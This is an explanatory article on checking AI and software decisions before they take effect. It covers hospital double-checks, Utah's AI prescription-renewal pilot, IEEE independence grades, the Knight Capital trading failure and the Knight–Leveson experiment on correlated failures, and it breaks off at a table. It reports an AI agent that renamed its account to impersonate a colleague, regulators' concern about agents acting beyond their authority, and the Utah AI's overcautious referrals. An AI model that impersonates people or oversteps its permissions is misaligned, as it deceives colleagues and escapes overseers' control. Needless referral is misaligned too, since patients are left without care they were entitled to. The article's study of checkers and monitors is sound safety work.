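# Independent verification of AI decisions before they take effect, and how the checker is qualified

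## What it means to check a decision before it takes effect

Independent verification means having work checked by a party that didn't produce it. Navies and space agencies use it for critical software, and hospitals use it for dangerous medicines. It has spread to AI systems, which now propose trades, write code and change databases. When a decision is hard to reverse, the check has to come before the decision takes effect.

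In a hospital that gives chemotherapy, a pharmacist recalculates the prescribed dose, fills a syringe and compares it with the order. A nurse then recalculates the dose from the order and compares the result with the syringe. This example comes from *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a patient-safety organisation. The pharmacist is the *producer*, meaning the person, program or AI model that proposes a decision or an artefact. The nurse is the *checker*, the person or system that accepts or rejects the proposal, which engineers also call a verifier, monitor, guard or judge. The injection is the *commitment*, the point after which the decision acts on the world and is hard or impossible to undo.

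Utah is trying the same arrangement with an AI as the producer. Software from the company Doctronic questions patients and proposes prescription renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* requires a licensed practitioner to authorise every request in the first phase of the pilot. Commitment comes at some point between the pharmacy receiving the renewal and the patient taking the first dose.

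### Checking before and monitoring afterwards

Monitoring after the fact works well enough if someone can repair the damage, but that is often doubtful with AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was kept. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Resetting the agent to an earlier state would not have restored the account's old name.

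The same researchers examined 95 failed runs, using an AI model to annotate them. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, which a restored agent would follow again. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. The tasks were sandboxed and hardly touched outside systems, so errors by agents that send payments and emails would probably be harder to repair.

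Utah plans to move from one kind of check to the other. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check a 10% sample of cases in the second phase and will sample at random in the third. A sample can show that the AI errs too often, and the company can then change it, but sampling cannot stop a bad renewal among the cases nobody checked. When the state's medical licensing board asked for an immediate suspension in April 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was reviewing every refill in Phase One. The department will not be able to give that answer once Phase One ends. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reported in October that the experiment had grown to four companies.

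Checking a decision before it takes effect takes time. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021) found that double-checks in children's wards took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) therefore recommends such checks only for a few high-risk drugs and tasks, and names lack of time as a recurring reason they fail. An automated trading system cannot wait six minutes for a person to check its decisions, so its checker has to be another program.

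Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens when the checker rejects a decision. The system can block the decision and do nothing further, fall back on another route, such as having the producer try again or giving the job to people, or refer the case to a person with the authority to decide. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, a framework for admitting AI output into safety-critical work, warns that a rejection does not guarantee that the fallback will deliver anything, or that what it delivers will be correct. The fallback therefore needs its own evidence. In Utah the fallback is a doctor. *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (Axios, 2026) reports that when its journalist tried to renew a normally eligible prescription, the software refused and passed the request to a video consultation. Blocking alone is safe only where doing nothing is safe, which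 is not the case for a patient who has run out of tablets.

### Three kinds of independence

In ISMP's example of a check that fails, a nurse holds up a syringe and a vial and says to a colleague, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" The colleague now knows the expected answer and will tend to see it. Most hospital double-checks seem to be of this sort. Westbrook and colleagues observed 298 nurses giving medicines to children. According to the later review *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, they found that nurses carried out over 90% of the required checks, but only about 1% of checks were fully independent. Checks in which the first nurse had primed the second brought no significant reduction in errors compared with a single nurse checking alone. The study was observational, so it cannot rule out every other explanation, but it suggests that a primed second check adds little.

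Software engineers have a more exact account of independence. It comes from IEEE 1012, a standard for checking software from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. In an annex to the 2004 edition, IEEE (2005) divides independence into three parts. (The current edition, which IEEE (2025) published in August 2025, covers hardware and whole systems as well.)

*Technical independence* means that the checkers took no part in the development and form their own understanding of the problem. It guards against subtle errors that people too close to a solution overlook. The checkers should also use their own tools. Where a separate version would cost too much, as with a compiler or a simulator, they may share the developer's, but they must first test it for faults that could mask errors in the software they are checking. IEEE exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use from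 this testing.

*Managerial independence* means that a separate organisation does the checking. That organisation chooses what to examine, which methods to use and when to do the work, and it reports to programme management without first asking the developers' permission. Without this independence, a checker who finds a fault may come under pressure from a manager who would prefer not to hear of it.

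*Financial independence* means that the developers don't control the budget for checking. If they did, they could divert the money when the project ran late and leave the check unfinished.

All three come in degrees, and IEEE grades five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
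| Modified | A separate team reporting to the firm that runs the development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation working side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | Other staff of the developer | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

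Regulations generally demand the classical form where a software failure could cost lives. Real organisations often don't fit neatly into the table's categories. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software* describes the safety office at the Johnson Space Center in the early 1990s, which reported to the centre's director and was outside the Space Shuttle programme's management, but got part of its money for checking Shuttle software from the Shuttle programme. NASA's *SWE-141* now requires independent checking on larger projects to have its own funding and management. However, the US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further a checking team was from the developers, the longer its findings took to reach them.

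IEEE wrote these definitions for teams that examine software during development, but they are just as useful for assessing the Utah doctors. The reviewing physicians are Doctronic's own, so they lack financial independence and most managerial independence. The state has begun a separate review. The physicians' technical independence is partial, because they use their own medical judgement but rely on information the AI gathered. If the software never asked about a symptom, the doctor may never learn of it.

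### Soundness and specification fidelity

A checker compares a proposal with a written statement of what is acceptable. Tan distinguishes the real requirement *R*, the written specification *S* and the checker *V*, which separates the failure of an unsound checker from that of an inaccurate specification. *V* is *sound* if every output it accepts satisfies *S*. *Specification fidelity* is how well *S* captures *R*. People usually express *R* in ordinary language and sometimes disagree about it.

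In an example from ISMP, a cancer patient's dose depends on body surface area. The prescriber may calculate the area, the electronic record recalculates it, a nurse practitioner confirms it and several pharmacists check it, while perhaps nobody verifies that the order is for the correct cycle and day of treatment. Each of those checks could be sound and the patient could still get the wrong treatment, because the specification left out the treatment schedule. Having another person recalculate the area would not catch that error.

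Proof can establish soundness in some cases, and engineers rely on testing and review in the rest. Fidelity is harder to establish because one side of the comparison is informal. Tan had an AI write a program defining the shape of an aircraft wing spar. The program passed all 23 automatic checks, but those checks covered the declared geometry, and a person still had to judge whether the part was adequate as engineering.

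Soundness guarantees that accepted outputs satisfy the specification, but not that rejected outputs violate it. A checker that rejected everything would therefore be sound but useless. Useful checkers also reject some correct outputs, because a sound checker must reject whatever it cannot confirm. Suppose a program accepts a dose only if it falls within the safe range for the patient's weight. If nobody has entered the weight, the program has to reject the dose, even if it is exactly right.

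Tan treats such rejections as reducing efficiency but not assurance. That seems correct for a design file that an AI can regenerate in a minute, but it is less convincing in medicine, where withholding a treatment can do harm. A checker's *false rejection rate* is the share of a producer's correct outputs that it blocks, and the Utah pilot gives a rough idea of one. In the first five months, the first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI proposed and wanted more information on the others, which a second physician then reviewed. At least one of the two found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases, so about two-thirds of the first physician's objections were unnecessary in the second physician's opinion, though the second physician may have been wrong.

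The AI also sent 28% of cases to a physician instead of proposing a renewal, and physicians judged 31% of those referrals overly cautious. The state's AI office described overcaution in a new system as "appropriate and welcome" in a data sheet quoted in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations*.

### How many errors get through

The *false acceptance rate* is the share of the producer's wrong outputs that the checker passes. With it, the basic arithmetic of checking is short:

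P(wrong output gets through) = P(wrong) × P(accepted, given wrong)

If 1% of a producer's outputs are wrong and the checker passes 5% of the wrong ones, then 5 outputs in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.05) are wrong and get through. ISMP makes the same calculation for hospitals. If the error rate is 10% and a double-check catches 95% of errors, the remaining error rate is 0.5%, or 1 in 200.

The second factor is the chance that the checker passes *this producer's actual errors*, and the checker's general record may be a poor guide to it. Suppose the 5% came from a trial with planted errors, but the producer's real errors are ones the checker tends to make too. If the checker misses 60% of those, then 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.006, and 60 errors in 10,000 decisions get through, twelve times as many as with a 5% miss rate.

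The share of errors that a second checker catches varies widely in the hospital studies that ISMP collects. In one simulation, a second nurse working from a checklist caught 15% of wrong-patient errors, and 80% once the checklist included a prompt to verify the patient's identity. In another, double-checking caught every wrong vial but only a third of the dosing errors. ISMP explains the variation by where an error starts. A second person rarely repeats a slip of arithmetic made in someone else's head, but a badly designed label can mislead both people. Engineers call it a *common-mode failure* when the producer and checker are wrong on the same input for a shared reason.

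False rejections also increase the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which matters to anyone who relies on those outputs. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are wrong, and a checker accepts 5 of those 100. If it also accepts all 9,900 correct outputs, about 0.05% of the outputs it accepts are wrong. If it rejects half of the correct outputs, that share doubles to about 0.1%, even though it still accepts only 5 wrong outputs.

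The 91% agreement in Utah measures how often a doctor accepted the AI's proposal, so it is neither of these figures. Nobody outside the company has yet established which proposals were wrong. Small samples also limit what anyone can conclude. Axios, citing Politico, reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug before full automation. By a standard statistical bound that Tan sets out, 250 independent cases with no errors would show, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate was below about 1.2%. Showing that it was below 0.1% would take 2,995 such cases. Both bounds hold only if the reviewing doctors catch every mistake.

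### In development and in service

A checker can work during development or while the system is in service. During development, it examines software or a design before anyone uses the product, as when a program searches aircraft code for faults. In service, it examines each decision as the system runs, as the Utah doctors do and as a program that limits drug doses would.

Different standards apply to each. For aircraft, the software standard DO-178C and its companion DO-330 govern the tools developers use to build and verify software. Qualifying such a tool means showing that a given project can rely on its output without verifying it again. A checker that runs aboard the aircraft is operational software, which DO-330 does not cover. Its makers must assure it as they would any other part of the system that could cause as much harm. A company that used the same program in both roles would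 have to qualify it as a tool and separately assure it as operational software.

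## Knight Capital and the US rule on checks before a trade

US law requires stockbrokers to run an automatic check on every order before it reaches an exchange, which can execute it in less than a millisecond. On 1 August 2012, the broker Knight Capital had no adequate check between its order router and the market. The router malfunctioned, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes of unwanted trades.

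The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, described the failure in detail in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled its case against the firm. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### What happened on 1 August 2012

Knight was a broker-dealer, a firm that trades shares both for customers and for itself, and it handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. Its router, a program called SMARS, split "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent these to exchanges. SMARS was therefore the producer, and commitment happened when an exchange executed a child order.

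In July 2012 Knight was preparing SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors, due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Knight also reused a yes-or-no flag, so that the "yes" setting that had once activated Power Peg would now activate the new code. Reusing the flag was safe only if Power Peg had been removed from every server.

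Power Peg also had an unnoticed fault. It had originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS, and Power Peg no longer stopped when a parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after the change.

Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a review.

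Knight had a warning that morning. From about 8:01 a.m., one of its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The fault was still in place when the market opened at 9:30.

Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which continuously sent child orders. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

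Knight's technology staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading. They had no clear guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made things worse because incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

SMARS turned 212 parent orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering over 397 million shares. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back. The trading also affected other investors. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

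### What the market access rule requires

Knight was already subject to Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 and explained it in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*. The rule ended a practice in which some brokers let customers such as hedge funds send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identifier, without any check. The SEC cited an estimate that this "naked" access made up 38% of average daily US share volume.

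A broker-dealer's controls must now be "reasonably designed" to reject any order that

- would take the customer, or the firm itself, over a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- has an unreasonable price or size, or appears to duplicate another order;
- breaks a regulation that applies before an order goes in, such as a halt in trading; or
- is for a security that the customer may not trade.

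The second item covers human mistakes as well as software faults. The SEC's example is a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 and enters 2 shares at $2,000. Brokers set the limits, which can differ between customers. For instance, a high-frequency trader may need a more tolerant test for duplicates than a private investor.

The controls must also be under the broker-dealer's "direct and exclusive control". Its staff must be able to monitor them in real time, and nobody else may decide to change them. The broker-dealer can buy the software from another company, but only from one that is independent of the customer. The broker-dealer must also investigate whether the software works and cannot simply rely on the vendor's assurance, even if the vendor is an exchange.

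Several firms objected to this requirement. One argued that customers' own risk software could be just as effective, and another proposed that a broker could buy a customer's system and disable the customer's access to it. The SEC kept the requirement because a customer that built or ran the controls would in effect be "policing itself". It made one exception, which lets a broker assign some regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is itself a registered broker-dealer and knows the final client better. The broker that assigns the checks remains responsible for them.

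The rule gives the checker managerial independence from the customer, but Knight's faulty orders came from its own router, so Knight was both producer and checker. The rule also covers a firm's own trading, but it does not require a separate department to run the controls.

### One threshold applied to a stream of orders

To show why checks have to come before a trade, the SEC described a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If staff take two minutes to notice, it will have sent 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

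Suppose the broker has set a capital threshold of $10 million. Before releasing each order, the checker adds the order's value to the total already sent and compares the result with the threshold.

| Order | Value | Total if released | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $6,000 | $6,000 | Accept |
| 1,666th | $6,000 | $9,996,000 | Accept |
| 1,667th | $6,000 | $10,002,000 | Reject |
| A later, smaller order | $2,000 | $9,998,000 | Accept |

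The first rejection comes after less than two seconds. The last row shows that the threshold alone does not switch the algorithm off, because an order small enough to stay within it is still accepted.

One firm asked the SEC to let brokers count only executed orders. In one example, if reports of executions arrived half a second late, another 500 orders worth $3 million would go out before the checker had an up-to-date count. The SEC therefore requires brokers to count orders as they enter the market.

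The SEC lets brokers discount orders that are unlikely to execute, since some strategies cancel most of theirs. If a tenth of a customer's orders have executed in the past, the broker might count each $6,000 order as $600. The checker would then release 16,666 orders, with a face value of almost $100 million, before reaching the limit. That is reasonable while the algorithm behaves as usual, but a malfunction might cause every order to execute. The discount would then be wrong just when the firm needed the limit, unless the checker corrected its estimate as orders executed. The SEC tells brokers to monitor the accuracy of the models they use to set these discounts.

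Thresholds can also block legitimate trades. A broker may divide a customer's $1 million limit into $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it cannot then move one exchange's unused allowance to another. A $300,000 order at a single exchange would fail even if the customer had traded nothing else.

### Where Knight's checks were

Knight did have controls, but none could stop the orders that SMARS was sending.

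| Control | What it did | Why it did not stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the customer interface and order management system | Looked for erroneous orders on their way to SMARS | The errors arose later, inside SMARS |
| Price cap | Kept prices within 9.5% of the best quote | It did not cover orders received before the opening for the opening auction, which included all 212 |
| $2 million position limit on the "33 Account" | Set a maximum for an account that held unmatched trades | Knight had not connected it to any automatic block |
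| PMON, a monitoring screen | Displayed positions after execution | It gave no alerts, did not show the limits and lagged when volume was high |

The 33 Account held, among other things, executions that Knight's systems could not match to an unfilled parent order, so the surplus trades collected there. If all $6.65 billion of Knight's unwanted positions had built up in the account at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million in under a second. Senior staff saw a large position growing on PMON when the market opened, but the account mixed trades from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where the position was coming from.

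### What a limit cannot judge

A working threshold would have made the accident much smaller. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, and at that rate a $10 million position would have lost $700,000. This estimate is rough because the threshold limits the size of a position, not the loss on it. A firm that has sold shares it does not own can lose more than their original value if the price rises far enough.

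The limit also has to be low enough to block harmful trading. A checker could have kept the total from ever exceeding $10 billion and still allowed everything Knight did that morning.

Limit checks are a poor test of whether a trade makes sense. Many of Knight's child orders probably looked ordinary one at a time, since each was for a stock that a customer had asked to trade. They were wrong because the customer's order was already complete. Detecting this requires comparing the orders leaving the router with those that entered it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the exchanges have already supplied 1,000, the checker should reject a child order for 100 more. The SEC said Knight lacked this check.

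The comparison is closer to what Knight wanted, which was to fill its customers' orders and then stop. But it depends on an accurate count of completed trades. If the checker had relied on the same broken count as Power Peg, both would have failed for the same reason, which is called a common-mode failure. A capital threshold is cruder, but it works even if nobody knows what the router was supposed to do.

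Neither check tests whether the original decision to trade was a good one. In October 2011, a Knight trading desk mistakenly generated price quotes from test data left over from a weekend exercise, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. A large firm could lose that much without breaching a firm-wide threshold. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same problem, without considering whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

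### The evidence that the checker works

The rule requires three kinds of evidence from the broker: a written description of its controls, a review of their effectiveness at least once a year, and an annual certification by its chief executive that the controls comply with the rule. Some firms wanted a compliance officer or an outside firm to sign instead, but the SEC insisted on the chief executive so that senior management would take responsibility.

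Knight produced all three, but each was defective. The written description at first left out a trading group that accounted for much of the firm's volume, and staff had to correct it before they could evaluate anything. The first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The participants concluded that Knight complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, which is weaker than stating that the controls did comply. The chief executive had not noticed this drafting mistake, and eight senior employees had signed supporting statements with a similar one.

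Even accurate paperwork would not have shown how many bad orders the controls would catch. A firm can test this more directly by sending deliberately wrong orders through the controls in a test environment. If Knight had simulated a router that kept sending orders after the parent order was complete, it would have found that nothing stopped them.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, encourages tests of this kind. Its December 2025 guidance, *Market Access Rule*, lists effective practices, including testing whether automatic blocks trigger when they should and whether the limits would stop errors in different scenarios, such as a large order in a thinly traded share. But the rule itself does not set a maximum false acceptance rate for a checker.

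FINRA also lists failings it has found at brokers, and some resemble Knight's. Some firms exempted certain order types from their price controls, much as Knight's price cap did not cover orders for the opening auction. Others used vendors' tools without understanding them, or kept no record of which controls their annual review had covered.

After the accident, Knight had to accept a more independent examination than the rule normally requires. The settlement required it to pay a $12 million penalty and hire a consultant to review its controls and software development. Knight paid the consultant but could not dismiss them without SEC staff's approval, and the consultant could not take other work from Knight for two years afterwards. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the rule.

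### Regulators and AI-driven trading

Regulators have since shifted some of their attention elsewhere. Morgan Lewis' *SEC and FINRA Enforcement Trends for Broker-Dealers* (2026) describes a "back to basics" emphasis on fraud against retail investors in 2025. Cases about trading systems continue. *SEC Censures OTC Link LLC Over Repeated Regulation SCI Failures* (2026) reports that the SEC fined the broker-dealer OTC Link $575,000 in September 2026, though under a separate regulation on the capacity, resilience and security of market technology.

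Regulators have so far relied mainly on existing rules for AI. FINRA published observations on AI agents in January 2026, and one risk it identified was agents acting beyond their intended authority, according to Orrick's *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services* (2026). In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA stated that its observations created no new requirements and that its rules, which it intends to be technology neutral, continue to apply. An order from an AI model must therefore pass the same limits as one from a conventional program like SMARS. InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* reported that clear limits on an agent's authority and good records of its actions were becoming baseline expectations, although no formal rule change had appeared.

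According to Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents*, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee asked the SEC's chairman in mid-2026 for the agency's view of AI trading, including the responsibilities of brokers and the accountability of AI developers. The request came after the retail broker Robinhood introduced AI trading tools. Under the market access rule, the broker is responsible for every order sent under its identifier, whether a person or an AI proposed it.

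That protects the broker and the market better than it protects the customer. An AI agent could put a customer's entire savings into one failing company without exceeding a credit limit, because the customer has the money to pay. A broker that supplies the agent and also sets the limits is both producer and checker, as Knight was.

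## The Knight–Leveson experiment on independent programs

A check on Knight Capital's router would have failed along with the router if both had relied on the same broken count. One remedy is to have a separate team write the checker, so that the two programs share no code. In the 1980s the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson (no connection with the trading firm) tested how much protection this gives. They had 27 people each write their own version of the same program. Two or more versions failed on the same input about ten times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent.

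Knight and Leveson were testing a method called *N-version programming*. Several teams write a program from one specification, a computer runs every version on each input, and the system uses the majority's answer, so each version checks the others. Engineers who calculated the reliability of such systems often assumed that failures were *statistically independent*, meaning that one version's failure on an input does not make another's failure on it more or less likely. Two versions that each fail once in 1,000 inputs would then fail together once in a million.

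IEEE's technical, managerial and financial independence are all forms of separation. Statistical independence concerns which inputs separately developed programs fail on. The Knight–Leveson experiment tested whether separation makes the programs' failures statistically independent.

### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

Knight and Leveson published the results in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Its input was up to 100 radar echoes, given as points on a plane, and a list of parameters. It tested the points against 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results into a decision. Each run produced 241 true-or-false values, including intermediate results.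 Knight and Leveson recorded a failure if any value was wrong or the program crashed.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a version in Pascal. They worked from a specification that had already been corrected once after an earlier experiment. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other, and answered questions by email to avoid giving informal hints. Each program then had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random inputs. The inputs were different for each program, because testing them all on the same set might have removed the same faults from all of them.

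The 27 programs then ran on a million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the outputs with those of a 28th "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million unusual radar events would take about 20 years to occur in real use.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, eight failed on fewer than 100 inputs, nine on between 100 and 1,000, and four on more than 1,000. The worst failed on 9,656, just under 1% of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed.

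| Versions failing on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

Some joint failures would happen by chance even if the versions failed independently. To work out how many, let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which version *i* failed. Under independence:

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = the sum, over all versions *i*, of pᵢ times (1 − pⱼ) for every other version *j*

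P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(no version fails) − P(exactly one fails)

If the programs failed independently at the observed rates, more than one would be expected to fail on about 127 inputs in a million, according to *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code. Knight and Leveson divided the difference between the expected and observed numbers by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the count would vary by chance. The result was 100.51, well above the 2.33 needed to reject independence with 99% confidence.

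Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 of the one million inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on every one of those 323. Version 20 failed on 936 inputs in all, so independent failures would have produced about 0.3 joint failures (323 × 936 / 1,000,000).

### Why separate programmers failed together

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults. Every shared fault in Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, which are on opposite sides of the United States.

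The programmers had instead misunderstood the same things. In one task, the program had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line. A programmer can do this by computing the angle at one of the points, which is 0° if the other two lie in the same direction and 180° if they lie in opposite directions. More than one programmer forgot the 180° case. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the surrounding code was different. The first program also failed every time the second did.

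Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and the rounding changed the answer in borderline cases. Programs that share a mistake do not always fail on the same inputs. The cosine mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one program fail because of it.

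Knight and Leveson thought the shared faults came from gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis, and that none came from an ambiguity in the specification. When asked which parts had been hardest, the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers.

About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. One possible reason is that testing removes one-off slips more easily than shared misconceptions. For example, a programmer who has forgotten that an angle can be 180° is unlikely to test that case.

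### The Eckhardt–Lee model

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee of NASA had already explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985) why programs written separately should not be expected to fail independently. They imagined a large population of programmers who could be given the same specification. For any input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the proportion of them whose programs would fail on it. This proportion is near 0 for an easy input and higher for a hard one.

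Now pick two programmers at random, and suppose they never communicate. On a particular input *x*, each program fails with probability θ(*x*), so both fail with probability θ(*x*)². In use, though, nobody knows which input will come next. The overall probability that both fail is therefore the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs. Writing E for this average:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

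A single program fails with probability E[θ], so independence would predict (E[θ])². The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, which gives

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Variance is zero only if θ is the same for practically every input, meaning that all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise it is positive, and two separately written programs will, on average, fail together more often than independence predicts. The result already assumes that the programmers are perfectly separated, so stricter rules against communication would not change it.

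Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.5 and the other 99% have θ = 0.

- One program fails with probability 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005.
- Independence predicts that two programs fail together with probability 0.005² = 0.000025.
- The true probability is 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, a hundred times as high.

Each program is right 99.5% of the time, but it fails only on the hard 1% of inputs, where the other program also fails with probability 0.5. A checker with this record would therefore be wrong on half of the producer's errors.

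Adding a third program and taking a majority vote would not help in this example, because on a hard input a majority of three fails half the time, as a single program does. If more than half of programmers would get an input wrong, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on it. Eckhardt and Lee also tried a milder distribution, in which no input caused more than 10% of programs to fail and a single version failed twice in 10,000 runs. They needed 17 versions to bring the failure probability below one in a billion, whereas five would have been enough if the versions failed independently.

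### Deliberately different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the two versions come from different development methods, A and B, each with its own hard inputs. The probability that both fail becomes

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

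The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for method A also tend to be hard for method B. If those inputs tend to be easy for method B instead, the covariance is negative and the two versions fail together less often than independence predicts.

In the example above, suppose each method has θ = 0.5 on 1% of inputs. If both methods have the same hard inputs, the joint failure probability is 0.0025, as before. If they share half of them, it falls to 0.00125, which is fifty times the probability if failures were independent. If they share none, the two versions never fail together.

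At Knight Capital, a capital threshold would have been a different kind of check, and a much stronger precaution than rewriting the router's count in another programming language.

It is difficult to show that two methods really have different hard inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reported in *Modelling software design diversity* that the correlation in the Knight–Leveson data was positive, and that a negative one had appeared only in a rather contrived experiment with deliberately planted errors. They saw no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project. Also, if method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, two programs from A may fail together less often than one from each.

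### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis, one of the original proposers of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual programming process and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered them point by point in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

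The reply compared program quality using failure rates. The 27 programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, while those in one of the critics' experiments had failed on 27%. Knight and Leveson conceded that the comparison might be unfair, since the critics may have chosen difficult test cases.

The critics also cited a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, including only one pair of identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because in their own experiment faults in apparently unrelated parts of two programs had sometimes made both fail on the same input. Independence is a statistical property of failures, and they found no evidence that the UCLA researchers had tested for it.

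Critics also complained that the experiment's six-page specification left little room for diversity, whereas UCLA's was 64 pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that the longer specification required particular algorithms and data structures, and so made the programs more alike.

A critic argued that a system gives a wrong answer only if a majority of versions make similar errors, so joint failures with different wrong outputs should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has still failed. That is true of an aircraft that needs continuous control. But the objection matters more for checkers than for voting systems. If a checker blocks any answer that differs from its own, two different wrong answers lead to a rejection, which may be harmless. Joint failure rates can therefore overstate such a checker's false acceptance rate. They overstate it less when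 the answer is yes or no, because two wrong answers are then always the same.

Knight and Leveson did not claim their result held for all software. They had tested one small problem, mostly with students who had little professional experience. But the critics' experiments also used students, and one of the Irvine programmers, who had more than ten years of professional experience, made faults that coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none. The strongest support for their result came from a NASA-led experiment in which students at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to UCLA's. One of the critics took part, and the researchers again rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

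### What later experiments found

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents from several companies in place of the students. The agents wrote programs in three languages from the 1986 specification, and 48 of 69 attempts passed the 200-input acceptance test. In the million-input run, 27 programs never failed, but 429 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

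Most of the faulty programs shared one mistake. Two of the 15 conditions test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Using different programming languages did little to prevent this. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both had failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

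All three experiments nevertheless found that a majority vote among three versions was, on average, better than a single version.

| Programmers | Versions | Average failure rate, one version | Average failure rate, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
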